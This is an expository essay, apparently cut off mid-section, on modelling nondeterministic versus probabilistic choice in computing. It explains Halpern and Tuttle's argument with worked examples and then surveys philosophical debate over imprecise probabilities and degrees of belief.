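# Modelling nondeterminism separately from probability: the Halpern–Tuttle argument and sets of possible alternatives

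## Choices with odds and choices without

A description of a system can list what may happen next with probabilities, as for a coin toss, or without them. Most models of computer networks, algorithms and protocols use both approaches, which makes it unclear what "the probability" of an outcome means.

In *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms*, Lynch, Saias and Segala describe a system that starts in state s0 and has two possible steps. The first is a fair coin toss, which leads to s1 or s2 with probability 1/2 each. The second leads to s1 with probability 1/3 and to s2 with probability 2/3. The description doesn't specify which step the system takes, so there is no single probability of reaching s1. It is 1/2 if the system takes the first step and 1/3 if it takes the second.

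The toss inside each step is a *probabilistic choice*, meaning that its options have given probabilities. The choice between the steps is a *nondeterministic choice*, meaning that the description gives the options but no probabilities. A modeller could add another coin toss to pick the step. A fair coin would make the probability of s1 5/12, and a biased one could make it any other number from 1/3 to 1/2. Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle argued in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (1993) that the modeller should leave out the extra coin and keep a separate probability for each way of making the choice.

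In work that includes choices both with and without probabilities, "nondeterminism" usually means only those without, but usage varies a little. *Proving probabilistic correctness statements*, for instance, uses the word for random choices too.

### Where choices without odds come from

The idea is nearly as old as the theory of computation. Alan Turing mentioned machines that halt at certain points until "some arbitrary choice has been made by an external operator", as Apt and Olderog (2022) recall in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*. Turing then worked with deterministic machines instead.

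In a randomised algorithm, the two kinds of choice are usually easy to tell apart. According to Lynch and colleagues, the probabilistic choices are typically those where the algorithm itself uses randomness, for example by calling a random-number generator. Everything else counts as nondeterministic, including when requests arrive. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that manages two pages of memory and keeps one of them in a cache, a fast store. If a requested page is not in the cache, the program fetches it and tosses a fair coin to decide which page the cache holds next. The coin toss has known odds, but the request is an input from outside, and the program comes with no statistics about its users.

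Scheduling is another source of nondeterminism. Concurrency (several processes running at once) was among the original motives for studying nondeterminism together with probability, according to *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025). Processes run at their own speeds, so the usual model puts their steps in a single sequence and leaves open, at every point, whose step comes next. Two processes with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways. Which one occurs depends on processor load, network traffic and many other factors that the programmer neither controls nor measures.

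Modellers also leave out probabilities when nobody knows the environment well enough to supply them. Parker's Oxford lecture course *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011) gives the example of a security protocol facing an unknown attacker. Zamir and Moses (2020) observe in *Probably Approximately Knowing* that, in protocols by which computers reach agreement, the modeller typically lets the scheduler decide freely which participants are faulty and how they misbehave. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* gives a milder case, in which a speaker types a message. The distribution over messages depends on whether the speaker is a teenager or an adult, but there is no distribution over the type of speaker. This has the same structure as the three-state system, with speakers in place of steps.

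Designers also leave choices open on purpose. A specification may set only a minimum and a maximum time for a message to arrive. Edsger Dijkstra's "guarded commands" language of 1975 made nondeterministic choice an ordinary part of programming. One of his programs finds a point where a function takes its largest value, and if several points tie, it may return any of them. Dijkstra had no reason to prefer one, so a rule for breaking ties would have added needless detail.

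The last source on Parker's list is abstraction. To make a model small enough to analyse, an analyst may merge states that behave similarly but not identically. Suppose a transmission fails with probability 0.01 from one state and 0.02 from another. The merged state has a nondeterministic choice between the two failure rates. The original system had only probabilities, so this choice without odds comes entirely from the analyst's merger.

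A list of options without probabilities is a weaker assumption than a coin toss. For example, another of Dijkstra's programs repeatedly chooses between adding 1 to a counter and stopping. If a fair coin made each choice, the probability of still running after n rounds would be 1/2ⁿ, and the program would stop with probability 1. With only the list, the program could add 1 forever. Apt and Olderog relate that Dijkstra at first required selection in "fair random order", which would have ruled this out, but called that decision a mistake a day later. Later authors defined fairness precisely as the requirement that an option that stays available must eventually be chosen. This restricts the choices without assigning them probabilities.

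Listing the possible alternatives without giving them probabilities still makes an assumption, because anything left off the list counts as impossible. Robot planners use the same distinction and are familiar with this problem. The first difficulty raised in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* is making the set of options large enough to cover everything that might happen.

### Angelic and demonic choice

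The word "nondeterministic" is also used in computational complexity theory. *Teaching Nondeterminism Through Programming* (Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues, 2016) treats this as one of two main "flavors" of nondeterminism, and the one students usually see first. A nondeterministic Turing machine can have several possible next moves at a given point. It accepts an input if at least one of the resulting computations accepts, and rejects only if all of them reject. To decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, such a machine "guesses" an assignment and checks it, and wrong guesses don't prevent it from accepting if another guess is right. Nobody has to make the guess because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, the definitions describe a tree of all possible computations, and the answer depends on whether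 the tree contains an accepting one.

Computer scientists call this *angelic* choice, because the best option counts. Robert Floyd brought it into programming in 1967. His example program places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. It picks a row for each queen without any rule for choosing, and fails if two queens attack each other. Only the successful executions count, and they yield exactly the solutions to the puzzle. In practice, a computer finds them by trying an option, backing up after a failure and trying the next.

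In Dijkstra's guarded commands, by contrast, a program is correct only if every possible execution gives the required result. This is *demonic* choice, in which one bad option is enough to make the program incorrect. It suits concurrent programs, because programmers cannot rely on a favourable schedule. It is also the usual view in work that combines probabilistic and nondeterministic choice. Under this view, as *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) describes it, the distribution of outcomes must meet the specification however an adversary settles the nondeterministic choices. An *adversary* is a rule that settles every such choice. It need not be hostile, and it is also called a scheduler when it decides which process moves next.

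Suppose the designer of the three-state system wants it to reach s1. The system does so with probability at least 1/3 if the nondeterministic choice is read as demonic, and can do so with probability 1/2 if it is read as angelic. Both figures come from the same pair of steps. The first matters when an outside party makes the choice, and the second when a programmer can use it to advantage. *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Automata* (2022) calls a figure of this kind a "probabilistic score", on the grounds that a property depending on both nondeterministic and probabilistic choice has no true probability.

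Demonic guarantees can be informative even for complicated systems. Lynch and colleagues analysed a randomised algorithm by Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin for the dining philosophers problem, in which processes are arranged in a ring and each needs two resources, one shared with each neighbour. They assumed that no process waits longer than one unit of time between steps. They proved that whenever some process is trying to obtain its resources, some process succeeds within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. The bound holds for every schedule that respects the timing assumption, including those that depend on all earlier coin tosses.

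### Runs, events and ranges of probability

A *run* is one complete possible history of a system. The three-state system has four runs, one of which is "first step, then s1". An *event* is a set of runs. For example, "the system ends in s1" is the event containing the two runs that finish there.

A *probability space* has three parts: a set of runs, a collection of events, and a function that gives each event in the collection a number from 0 to 1. The whole set of runs gets 1, and if no two of several events can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. If the collection contains an event, it must also contain the opposite event, and if it contains a sequence of events, it must contain the event that at least one of them occurs. If the system takes the first step, the space consists of two runs with probability 1/2 each. The probability of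 a finite sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities along the way, so three heads in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/8.

An event is *measurable* in a given space if the space assigns it a probability. "The system ends in s1" is measurable in the space for the first step, where its probability is 1/2, and in the space for the second, where it is 1/3. It is not measurable in a space that combines all four runs using only the numbers in the description, because the description doesn't include the probability of taking each step.

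The *expectation*, or expected value, of a quantity is its average weighted by probability. A ticket that pays 6 euros if the system ends in s1, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 3 euros under the first step and 2 euros under the second.

Each step also gives a distribution over the two final states, (1/2, 1/2) or (1/3, 2/3). These form a *set of distributions*, or credal set, none of which is singled out or given a weight. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability it gets across the set, and the *upper probability* is the largest. For s1 they are 1/3 and 1/2, and for s2 they are 1/2 and 2/3. Unlike ordinary probabilities, the lower probabilities of s1 and s2 add up to only 5/6, although the system is certain to end in one of the two states. The *lower expectation* of the ticket, its smallest expected value across the set, is 2 euros.

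When there are infinitely many ways to settle the choices, there may be no smallest or largest probability. In an example from Parker, one option gives tails with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads back to a choice, while the other tosses a fair coin and ends the process. Tossing the coin at once gives tails a probability of 0.5. Trying the first option once before the coin gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and trying it up to twice gives 0.755. Each further try brings the probability closer to 1, but no finite number of tries reaches it. The strict definitions therefore use the infimum and the supremum, the tightest lower and upper bounds, whether or not any member of the set attains them.

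### Conditional probability and knowledge

The remaining two notions concern what someone inside the system can infer from the evidence. Zamir and Moses adapt an example from Halpern and Tuttle. Alice has a flag that is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. If it is 0, she does nothing. If it is 1, she sends Bob two messages and later fires. Each message is independently lost with probability 0.1. Bob fires too if at least one message arrives. Either way, he sends back a "Yes" or a "No", which may also get lost.

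The *conditional probability* of an event A given an event B is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of B (which must not be zero). Suppose Bob receives nothing. Either the flag was 0, which has probability 1/2, or it was 1 and both messages were lost, which has probability 1/2 × 1/100. The conditional probability that Alice will fire is then 0.005/0.505, or 1 in 101.

If the flag is instead set without odds, "Alice is firing" is no longer a measurable event for Bob at that moment, as Zamir and Moses point out. Alice is certain to fire if the flag was 1 and certain not to if it was 0, but the model has no odds for the flag with which to average the two cases.

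In this literature, an agent *knows* a fact if it is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. If Bob's "No" reaches Alice, Bob holds fire in every situation compatible with her information, so she knows that he will not fire. If no reply arrives, she cannot rule out either case, so she does not know whether he will fire, even though the probability that he does is 0.99. We can determine what an agent knows without using odds. For example, when a message from Alice reaches Bob, he knows that the flag was 1, whether a coin or something else set it.

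### How the question arose

The problem grew out of randomised algorithms for concurrent systems, which Rabin and others developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. Proofs that these algorithms were correct had to handle coin tosses and arbitrary schedules together. Amir Pnueli pointed out that one should treat all the nondeterministic choices in an execution as fixed when reasoning about probabilities in such programs. Rabin in 1982 and Moshe Vardi in 1985, whom *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* cites on this point, argued that any mixture of moves reduces to one nondeterministic move at the start followed by probabilistic or deterministic ones. Michael Fischer and Lenore Zuck connected probability with belief by studying coordinated attack, a problem in which two parties must attack together while relying on messages that may not arrive. They showed that if a deterministic protocol coordinates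 the attack with probability p, then an attacker's average degree of belief that the other is attacking is at least p. Halpern and Tuttle took up both lines of work and asked what probabilities an agent should use in a system that also contains choices without odds. They presented their answer in *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries* at a distributed computing conference in 1989, and the full version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in September 1993.

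## The Halpern–Tuttle argument, step by step

Halpern and Tuttle argue from a small example that they credit to Moshe Vardi. An agent receives an input bit. If the bit is 0, the agent tosses a fair coin, and if it is 1, the agent tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. What is the probability of heads?

The example has the same structure as the three-state system of Lynch and colleagues, with the input bit in place of the choice between steps. Heads has probability 1/2 on input 0 and 2/3 on input 1. The description gives no probabilities for the inputs, so calculating an overall probability of heads as 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12 requires the unsupported assumption that they are equally likely. The bit might come from a user, another program, or an opponent who knows about the coins.

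If the bit is 1 with probability p, the probability of heads is (1 − p) × 1/2 + p × 2/3 = 1/2 + p/6, which ranges from 1/2 to 2/3 depending on p. Choosing a single probability for heads therefore means assuming a probability for the input bit. For example, a 0.55 probability of heads implies that the bit is 1 with probability 0.3, and 0.65 implies 0.9.

A modeller can assume a particular distribution for the bit, assume that it has an unknown distribution, or use no distribution. Halpern and Tuttle argue for the last option.

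### Assuming a distribution

A modeller who assumes the input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 can prove that the system produces heads with probability 7/12, or about 0.583. The proof is sound, but it only covers systems whose inputs follow that assumption. If the bit is always 0, the probability is 1/2, and a designer who relied on 7/12 overestimated the chance of heads.

The error is small here because the two coins are similar, but it can be much larger. For example, a program that is supposed to recognise prime numbers might answer "composite" to every input. Only about 1 in 230 of the whole numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. If every number in that range is equally likely as an input, the program is right with probability above 99.5%, but it is always wrong for a user who enters only primes.

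The objection applies to a distribution that the modeller adds only to obtain a single number, not to one that someone has good grounds for. If the program itself draws its input at random, for example, the odds are part of the description and the choice of input is probabilistic.

### Leaving the distribution unknown

A more cautious modeller assumes that the input follows some unknown distribution and looks for guarantees that hold under every possible one. For guarantees about an event's probability, this is exactly equivalent to assuming no distribution, although it seems to be a compromise between that and assuming a particular one.

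To state this precisely, let P_x(E) be the probability of an event E when the input is x. A *prior* p is a distribution over the inputs, which gives each input x a probability p(x). Under that prior, the probability of E is Σ p(x)P_x(E), the average of the separate probabilities weighted by how likely each input is. The claim is that

inf over p of Σ p(x)P_x(E) = inf over x of P_x(E).

The left side is the lower probability of E across all priors, and the right side is its lower probability across all inputs.

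Let m be the right side. Each P_x(E) is at least m, so their average Σ p(x)P_x(E) is at least m for every prior, and the left side is therefore at least m. Conversely, under the prior that gives an input x probability 1, the average is P_x(E), so the left side is at most P_x(E). This holds for every x, so the left side is also at most m, and the two sides are equal.

In Vardi's example, the left side is the infimum of 1/2 + p/6, which is 1/2, and the right side is the smaller of 1/2 and 2/3, which is also 1/2. So "heads has probability at least c, whatever the distribution of the bit" is true for exactly the same values of c as "heads has probability at least c, whatever the bit".

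The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed gives the upper probability. It also works for expected values, as long as the quantity is bounded. The extremes of conditional probabilities also come from single inputs. After an observation, the probability of E under a prior is still an average of its conditional probabilities on the separate inputs, but with more weight than before on inputs that made the observation likely.

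In Zamir and Moses's flag example, the probability that Alice fires, given that Bob received no message, depends on the prior probability that the flag is 1. It is 1/101 if the flag is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and almost 1/2 if the flag is 1 with probability 0.99. Across all priors it ranges from 0 to 1, so Bob learns nothing about whether Alice will fire by assuming only that the flag has some unknown distribution.

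The equivalence also explains why it often makes no difference whether an adversary may randomise. In *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, the adversary can make a choice in any way, "including by flipping a biased coin". Zamir and Moses note that an adversary in Halpern and Tuttle's sense can fix either a single initial state or a distribution over initial states. If the adversary chooses the input at random, an event's probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under the separate inputs, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

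*Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* uses this connection to translate between two descriptions of a system. One has a separate probability space for each initial choice. The other has the set of all distributions over the runs that agree with those separate spaces once the choice is known. For Vardi's example, that set has one member for each value of p. The definition also requires everything an agent might observe to have positive probability, which excludes p = 0 and p = 1 if an agent sees the bit. The lower probability of heads is still 1/2, because p can be arbitrarily close to 0, but no distribution in the set gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2.

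Assuming an unknown distribution does help if the modeller knows something about it. The proof relies on allowing every prior, including those that give a single input probability 1. If the modeller has reason to believe that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of heads lies between about 0.567 and 0.6, a much narrower range than 1/2 to 2/3.

Repetition can also help. If the system runs 1,000 times and each bit is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, the proportion of heads will probably be close to 1/2 + p/6, so an observer can estimate p. If the bits may arrive in any pattern, such as 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, there is no fixed p to estimate. Supposing that a distribution exists helps only with a further assumption, either about the range of p or that p stays the same across runs.

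An unknown distribution also doesn't give a single numerical answer to Vardi's question. To get one, the modeller would have to average over the possible values of p, which requires a second-level distribution, a distribution over distributions. If all values of p are equally likely, their average is 1/2 and the probability of heads is again 7/12. If the second-level distribution gives p an average of 0.9, the probability of heads is 0.65. The system provides no more basis for choosing a second-level distribution than for choosing a value of p.

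The modeller then faces the original problem one level up. Choosing a second-level distribution amounts to assuming a prior, since only the average value of p affects the answer. If the modeller leaves it unknown, the equivalence proof applies again, with distributions in place of inputs. Adding a third level would not help either.

### Using no distribution

The remaining approach keeps the two probabilities separate. Heads has probability 1/2 on input 0 and 2/3 on input 1, so the guarantee for the whole system is that heads has probability at least 1/2 on every input.

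In a short summary of this work in *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, Halpern describes the method as splitting one large space into several, essentially one for each possible input. He concedes that this may look ad hoc, but answers that each space corresponds to playing against a different adversary. Replacing inputs with adversaries extends the method to systems that make nondeterministic choices throughout a run.

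The modeller still has to decide how to split the runs into separate probability spaces. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* gives the example of a system in which Bob types a string and a cosmic ray may corrupt it. The ray strikes with a small probability ε and has n equally likely effects. One model has a separate space for each string. Every space then contains one undamaged run with probability 1 − ε and n damaged runs with probability ε/n each, and the model needs no information about what Bob tends to type. Another model has a separate space for each type of speaker. It has fewer spaces and can support stronger guarantees, but it requires knowing how often each type of speaker types each string. A modeller can therefore assign probabilities to the part of the input choice where the odds are known and leave the rest open.

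### An action with the same probability on every input

A footnote in Halpern and Tuttle's paper raises a puzzle for the approach of using a single probability space and leaving the bit without a probability. The agent now tosses a fair coin whatever the bit is. It performs a certain action if the bit is 1 and the coin lands heads, or if the bit is 0 and the coin lands tails. The action therefore has probability 1/2 on either input.

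It seems obvious that the action has probability 1/2, and that we can know this without assigning a probability to the bit. But a single probability space over all the runs cannot assign a probability to the action without also assigning one to the bit.

The system has four runs: (1, heads), (1, tails), (0, heads) and (0, tails). Heads is a measurable event with probability 1/2. Suppose the action is measurable too. If two events are measurable, so is the event that both occur, because it is the opposite of at least one of them failing to occur. The rest takes three steps:

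1. "Heads, and the agent acts" is measurable. It contains only the run (1, heads).
2. "Tails, and the agent does not act" is measurable. It contains only the run (1, tails).
3. The event that one of these two occurs is measurable. It is the event that the bit is 1.

So the rules of probability spaces require the bit to have a probability, but the known facts don't determine it. If (1, heads) has probability a, then (0, heads) has probability 1/2 − a, because heads has probability 1/2 in total. The action consists of (1, heads) and (0, tails) and also has probability 1/2, so (0, tails) has probability 1/2 − a, which leaves a for (1, tails). The bit is then 1 with probability 2a. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1/2, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

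This difficulty differs from the one with Vardi's two coins, where the probability of heads varied with p, so choosing a probability for heads meant choosing p. Here the probability of the action is 1/2 for every p, and a distribution on the bit is needed only to satisfy the rules.

Pacuit and Sack's lecture slides *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2009) compare several models of this example from the standpoint of an observer who sees neither the bit nor the coin. In a single space where only the coin's outcome is measurable, the observer's ignorance of the bit is clear, but the action has no probability. With two spaces, one for each value of the bit, the action has probability 1/2 in both, so the observer can say that its probability is 1/2 without assigning probabilities to the bit's values. With four spaces, one for each run, the action has probability 0 or 1, and the observer doesn't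 know which.

Halpern and Tuttle's method produces the two-space model, which gives the intuitive answer. Pacuit and Sack also note that using several spaces has the disadvantage that the model must include every probability distribution the observer considers possible. For a completely uncertain observer, there are infinitely many.

A critic could instead reject the rule that forced a probability on the bit. Mathematicians also study collections of events under a weaker rule, which requires the union of two events to be included only if the two cannot occur together. "Heads", "tails", "acts" and "does not act", along with the certain event and the impossible one, form such a collection. Each of the four can have probability 1/2 while the bit has none. But "heads, and the agent acts" then has no probability either, which makes it awkward to reason about the coin and the action together. The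 footnote's proof therefore holds for standard probability spaces, but not for every way of assigning probabilities.

The figure of 1/2 also depends on the bit being chosen without knowledge of how the coin lands. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* compares two programs in which an adversary sets one variable and a fair coin sets another. If the adversary goes first, the variables match with probability 1/2. If the coin comes first and the adversary can see it, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues designed their logic for adversaries that cannot see random outcomes, and it uses probabilistic independence to keep those outcomes hidden. In Halpern and Tuttle's example, the input arrives before the toss, so it cannot depend on the result.

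### What a primality test establishes

The same distinction affects how one should describe Michael Rabin's randomised test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the algorithm picks a smaller number at random and uses it in a quick calculation. If n is composite, the calculation proves it for at least half of the possible picks. If n is prime, no pick can produce such a proof. The algorithm answers "composite" if its pick proves n composite, and "prime" otherwise.

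One round of the test is therefore always right about primes, and it is wrong about any composite number with probability at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with independent picks, a composite number goes undetected with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

Halpern and Tuttle consider it a mistake to say, as people often do, that a number which passes the test is prime with high probability. The number is an input, and nobody has specified probabilities for the inputs. Only the picks are random, and they don't affect whether the number is prime. Halpern's example of an input that should not get a probability is 127,531, which equals 73 × 1,747. It is therefore composite in every run of the algorithm, including the very rare runs in which all 20 picks fail to reveal this.

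The correct statement is that on every input, the algorithm answers correctly with high probability. The probability comes entirely from the algorithm's own random choices. The statement also rules out the program that always answers "composite", which is right about most numbers but wrong about every prime.

The difference matters in practice because the same test result can leave a number almost certainly prime or almost certainly composite, depending on its source. Suppose a number passes ten rounds, each of which had exactly a 1/2 chance of missing that the number is composite, if it is. If the number came from a source that supplies primes half the time, the conditional probability that it is prime is 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. If only one number in a million from that source is prime, the conditional probability is about 0.1%.

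Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, point out that a "Yes" from a highly reliable algorithm need not make a statement probable, because the prior also matters. They propose to describe such an answer as evidence. The weight of the evidence for a hypothesis is the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. For instance, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads. Heads has probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair, so the evidence for "double-headed" has weight 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

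The calculation doesn't use a prior, and Halpern and Pucella warn against reading the result as a probability, even though Bob would also get 2/3 by starting with equal odds on the two kinds of coin. The weight lets someone without a prior report how strongly the toss favours one hypothesis. Anyone who has a prior can combine it with the weight to get a conditional probability.

### The pragmatic claim and the philosophical claim

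Halpern concludes in his summary that for events such as input values, it is "inappropriate (at least, at this level of analysis) to assume probabilities". This can be read as a pragmatic claim, that a modeller who wants to prove a system correct loses nothing by leaving such probabilities out, or as a philosophical claim, that modelling these choices probabilistically is wrong in principle. The arguments support the pragmatic claim much better than the philosophical one.

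The equivalence proof supports the pragmatic claim by showing that any minimum probability that holds under all priors can be proved without mentioning a prior. *Automated Attacker Synthesis for Distributed Protocols* (2020), which describes a method for finding attacks on protocols automatically, uses nondeterminism instead of probability for practical reasons, because probabilistic models require knowing in advance how likely events are and nondeterministic models take less computation to check.

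That work also mentions an attack that is possible but too unlikely to be interesting, in which the attacker guesses the large number on which an RSA encryption key is based. A model without probabilities cannot distinguish this guess from a serious threat. Halpern and Tuttle's approach can if the attacker guesses at random, because the odds of a random guess are known and remain in the model.

A critic can still question whether a guarantee for every input is what the modeller needs. Suppose a designer who wants heads can choose between Vardi's system and another that gives heads with probability 0.51 on either input. The second guarantees a higher probability of heads, 0.51 against 0.5. But Vardi's system is more likely to produce heads if the probability that the input bit is 1 exceeds 0.06. A designer who is fairly sure that ones are common has a good reason to choose Vardi's system,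 but a model without a prior leaves that reason out. The textbook section *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* makes a similar point about robot planning, where dropping probabilities removes many modelling difficulties but leaves the planner with the shortcomings of worst-case analysis.

The equivalence proof doesn't support the philosophical claim. If assuming an unknown distribution leads to the same guarantees as assuming no distribution, then a modeller who insists that the bit has an unknown distribution can prove everything that Halpern and Tuttle can. The proof means that we don't need the distribution to prove those guarantees, but it gives no reason to think that there isn't one.

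The complaint that nothing in the system supplies the odds assumes that probabilities have to come from the system. Rand and Zdancewic (2016) take such a view in *Models for Probabilistic Programs with an Adversary*, describing nondeterminism as a lack of knowledge and probability as how often to expect an outcome. A Bayesian who treats probabilities as degrees of belief would reject this contrast, because degrees of belief are meant for cases where knowledge is lacking.

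The regress to distributions over distributions depends on a similar premise. It arises when a modeller treats p as an unknown fact about the world and wants a further distribution to describe that uncertainty. If p is the modeller's own degree of belief, it isn't unknown in that way and needs no second level. The regress argument doesn't settle whether people have such precise degrees of belief about an arbitrary input.

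The other two examples have limited bearing on the philosophical claim. The matching action shows that a standard space needs some probability for the bit, which a Bayesian is willing to supply. The primality test shows that the algorithm's random picks don't make a particular number prime or composite. Neither example settles whether someone who hasn't factored 127,531 may be uncertain whether it is prime and express that uncertainty as a probability.

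Halpern later accepted something close to this. Halpern and Pucella write that Bob's coin is either double-headed or not, but that if Bob has to make decisions that depend on which it is, it seems reasonable for him to assign a subjective probability to its being double-headed. The qualification "at this level of analysis" leaves room for the same view. A programmer proving that Rabin's test works can leave out the probabilities of the inputs, but a user deciding whether to rely on a particular number may have good reason to include them.

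## Can a choice really lack a probability?

The philosophical claim is that some choices have no probability, so assigning one is a mistake and not just an unnecessary step in a proof. Whether this is true depends on whether a probability is a frequency, a physical chance or a degree of belief.

Some choices have no long-run frequency, either because they happen only once or because the proportion of times each outcome occurs never settles. Suppose an input bit arrives in blocks that double in length, starting with one 1, two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s. The proportion of 1s so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions physical processes whose frequencies vary like this, for which a pair of bounds may be the best description.

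A physical chance is a property of the set-up itself, like a radioactive atom's tendency to decay within an hour. Nobody has found such a tendency in a user who types an input. If the laws of nature are deterministic, each value of the bit has a chance of 0 or 1, but that doesn't help a modeller who can't tell which. So if probabilities are frequencies or chances, it is plausible that a choice lacks the kind of probability that a coin toss has.

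Degrees of belief are different, because someone can be 70% confident that the bit is 1 even if the user typed it yesterday. Here, the claim that the bit has no probability has to mean that a rational person could consider all the available evidence and still have no precise degree of belief about it. Most of the dispute is about whether that is possible.

### Savage's theorem

The best-known argument that a rational person has a probability for everything is Leonard Savage's, published in 1954. Savage started with preferences between acts, describing each act by its result in every possible state of the world, and listed conditions that rational preferences should meet. One condition, completeness, is that for any two acts, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Another is that if two acts have the same result in some states, those states don't affect which act is better. Savage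 proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution over the states.

The number comes from a choice between two bets. A woman chooses between a prize if the input bit is 1 and the same prize if a wheel stops in its shaded part. She prefers to bet on the bit when the shaded part is tiny, and on the wheel when the shading covers almost all of it. Savage's conditions guarantee that her preference switches at a single point as the shading grows. If she switches when 30% of the wheel is shaded, her probability that the bit is 1 is 0.3.

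But she may have no such point. Perhaps she prefers the bit below 20% and the wheel above 60%, and can't decide in between. Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, distinguishes this indecision from indifference, which is a judgement that two options are equally good. Small improvements reveal the difference. If she is indifferent at 40%, adding a euro to the wheel's prize makes her prefer the wheel, but if she is undecided, she may remain so.

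Without completeness, the same reasoning leads to a set of distributions. Each way of filling in her missing preferences gives one distribution, and together these distributions cover every probability from 0.2 to 0.6. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) cites a 1980 result by Giron and Rios that rationality axioms for partial preferences lead to a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members. So Savage's theorem shows that complete preferences require a single distribution, but it assumes that rational preferences are complete. Kaplan thinks that completeness can be a fault, because the evidence may not support a full ranking.

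### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue for probabilities. Suppose a man prices two tickets, one that pays 1 euro if the bit is 1 and another that pays 1 euro if it is 0, and agrees to buy or sell either at its price. If he prices both at 40 cents, a bookmaker can buy the pair for 80 cents and collect 1 euro whatever the bit is. If he prices both at 60 cents, the bookmaker can sell him the pair for 1.20 euros. He avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 1 euro. A combination of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and similar examples support the other rules of probability.

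Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, replies that the argument assumes a single price for buying and selling, although stock markets have separate ones. A trader who knows only the description of Vardi's two coins might pay up to 1/2 euro for a ticket on heads and sell one for no less than 2/3. The corresponding prices for tails are 1/3 and 1/2. A bookmaker who sells the trader both tickets therefore receives at most 5/6 of a euro for a pair worth 1 euro, and one who buys both pays at least 7/6. So no bookmaker can profit from the trader's lack of a single probability for heads.

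Halpern cites results by Smith (1961) and Williams (1976) that a trader with two prices is rational exactly when the prices determine lower and upper probabilities. The Dutch book argument therefore doesn't require a single distribution. But a gap between the prices doesn't prove that the trader lacks a single distribution, since people with precise beliefs may also leave a gap if they suspect that the other side knows more.

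### Indifference and the unknown coin

The *principle of indifference* gives alternatives equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them, so it gives the input bit a probability of 1/2. Halpern retells an example by Henry Kyburg that shows how this can go wrong. Nobody knows the bias of a certain coin, so indifference gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the tosses are also independent, the number of heads in a million tosses has an average of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so it lies between 498,000 and 502,000 with probability above 99.9%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias would therefore be almost certain that about half the tosses will land heads.

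A defender of precise probabilities can blame the assumption that the tosses are independent. When the bias is unknown, each toss gives information about the next. If we apply indifference to the bias instead, making every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the first toss still lands heads with probability 1/2, but after one head the probability of another is 2/3. Every number of heads from 0 to a million is then equally likely, and the probability of a result between 498,000 and 502,000 is only about 0.4%. Kyburg's example refutes the combination of independence and indifference about each toss, but a person can reject that combination and still have a single distribution.

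It is harder to justify being indifferent about the bias rather than some other quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Jake Chandler that indifference about equivalent quantities gives conflicting probabilities. Suppose we know only that someone walks at between 1 and 2 metres per second. Indifference about the speed gives a probability of 1/2 that it exceeds 1.5. But we could equally describe the walker by the time taken per metre, which is between 1/2 and 1 second, and indifference about that time gives the same event a probability of only 1/3. Climate scientists face this problem in practice, because the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. The set of all distributions avoids the conflict because it is the same set under both descriptions.

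*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review in statistics, attributes such problems to the belief that a single probability can capture both chance and ignorance. Defenders of precise probabilities can answer that a distribution over the coin's bias records the difference, even when the probability of heads on the next toss is the same. After one head, a coin known to be fair still has probability 1/2 of heads, while the unknown coin has 2/3. This answer works once someone has a distribution over the bias, but it doesn't show which distribution to use.

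### Elga's case for sharp probabilities

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argues that imprecise beliefs lead to bad choices, even for people who can refuse both sides of a bet. He imagines someone who cares only about money and knows they will be offered two bets, one right after the other, on a statement H such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both gives a certain profit of $5, and refusing both gives nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will take at least one of the bets.

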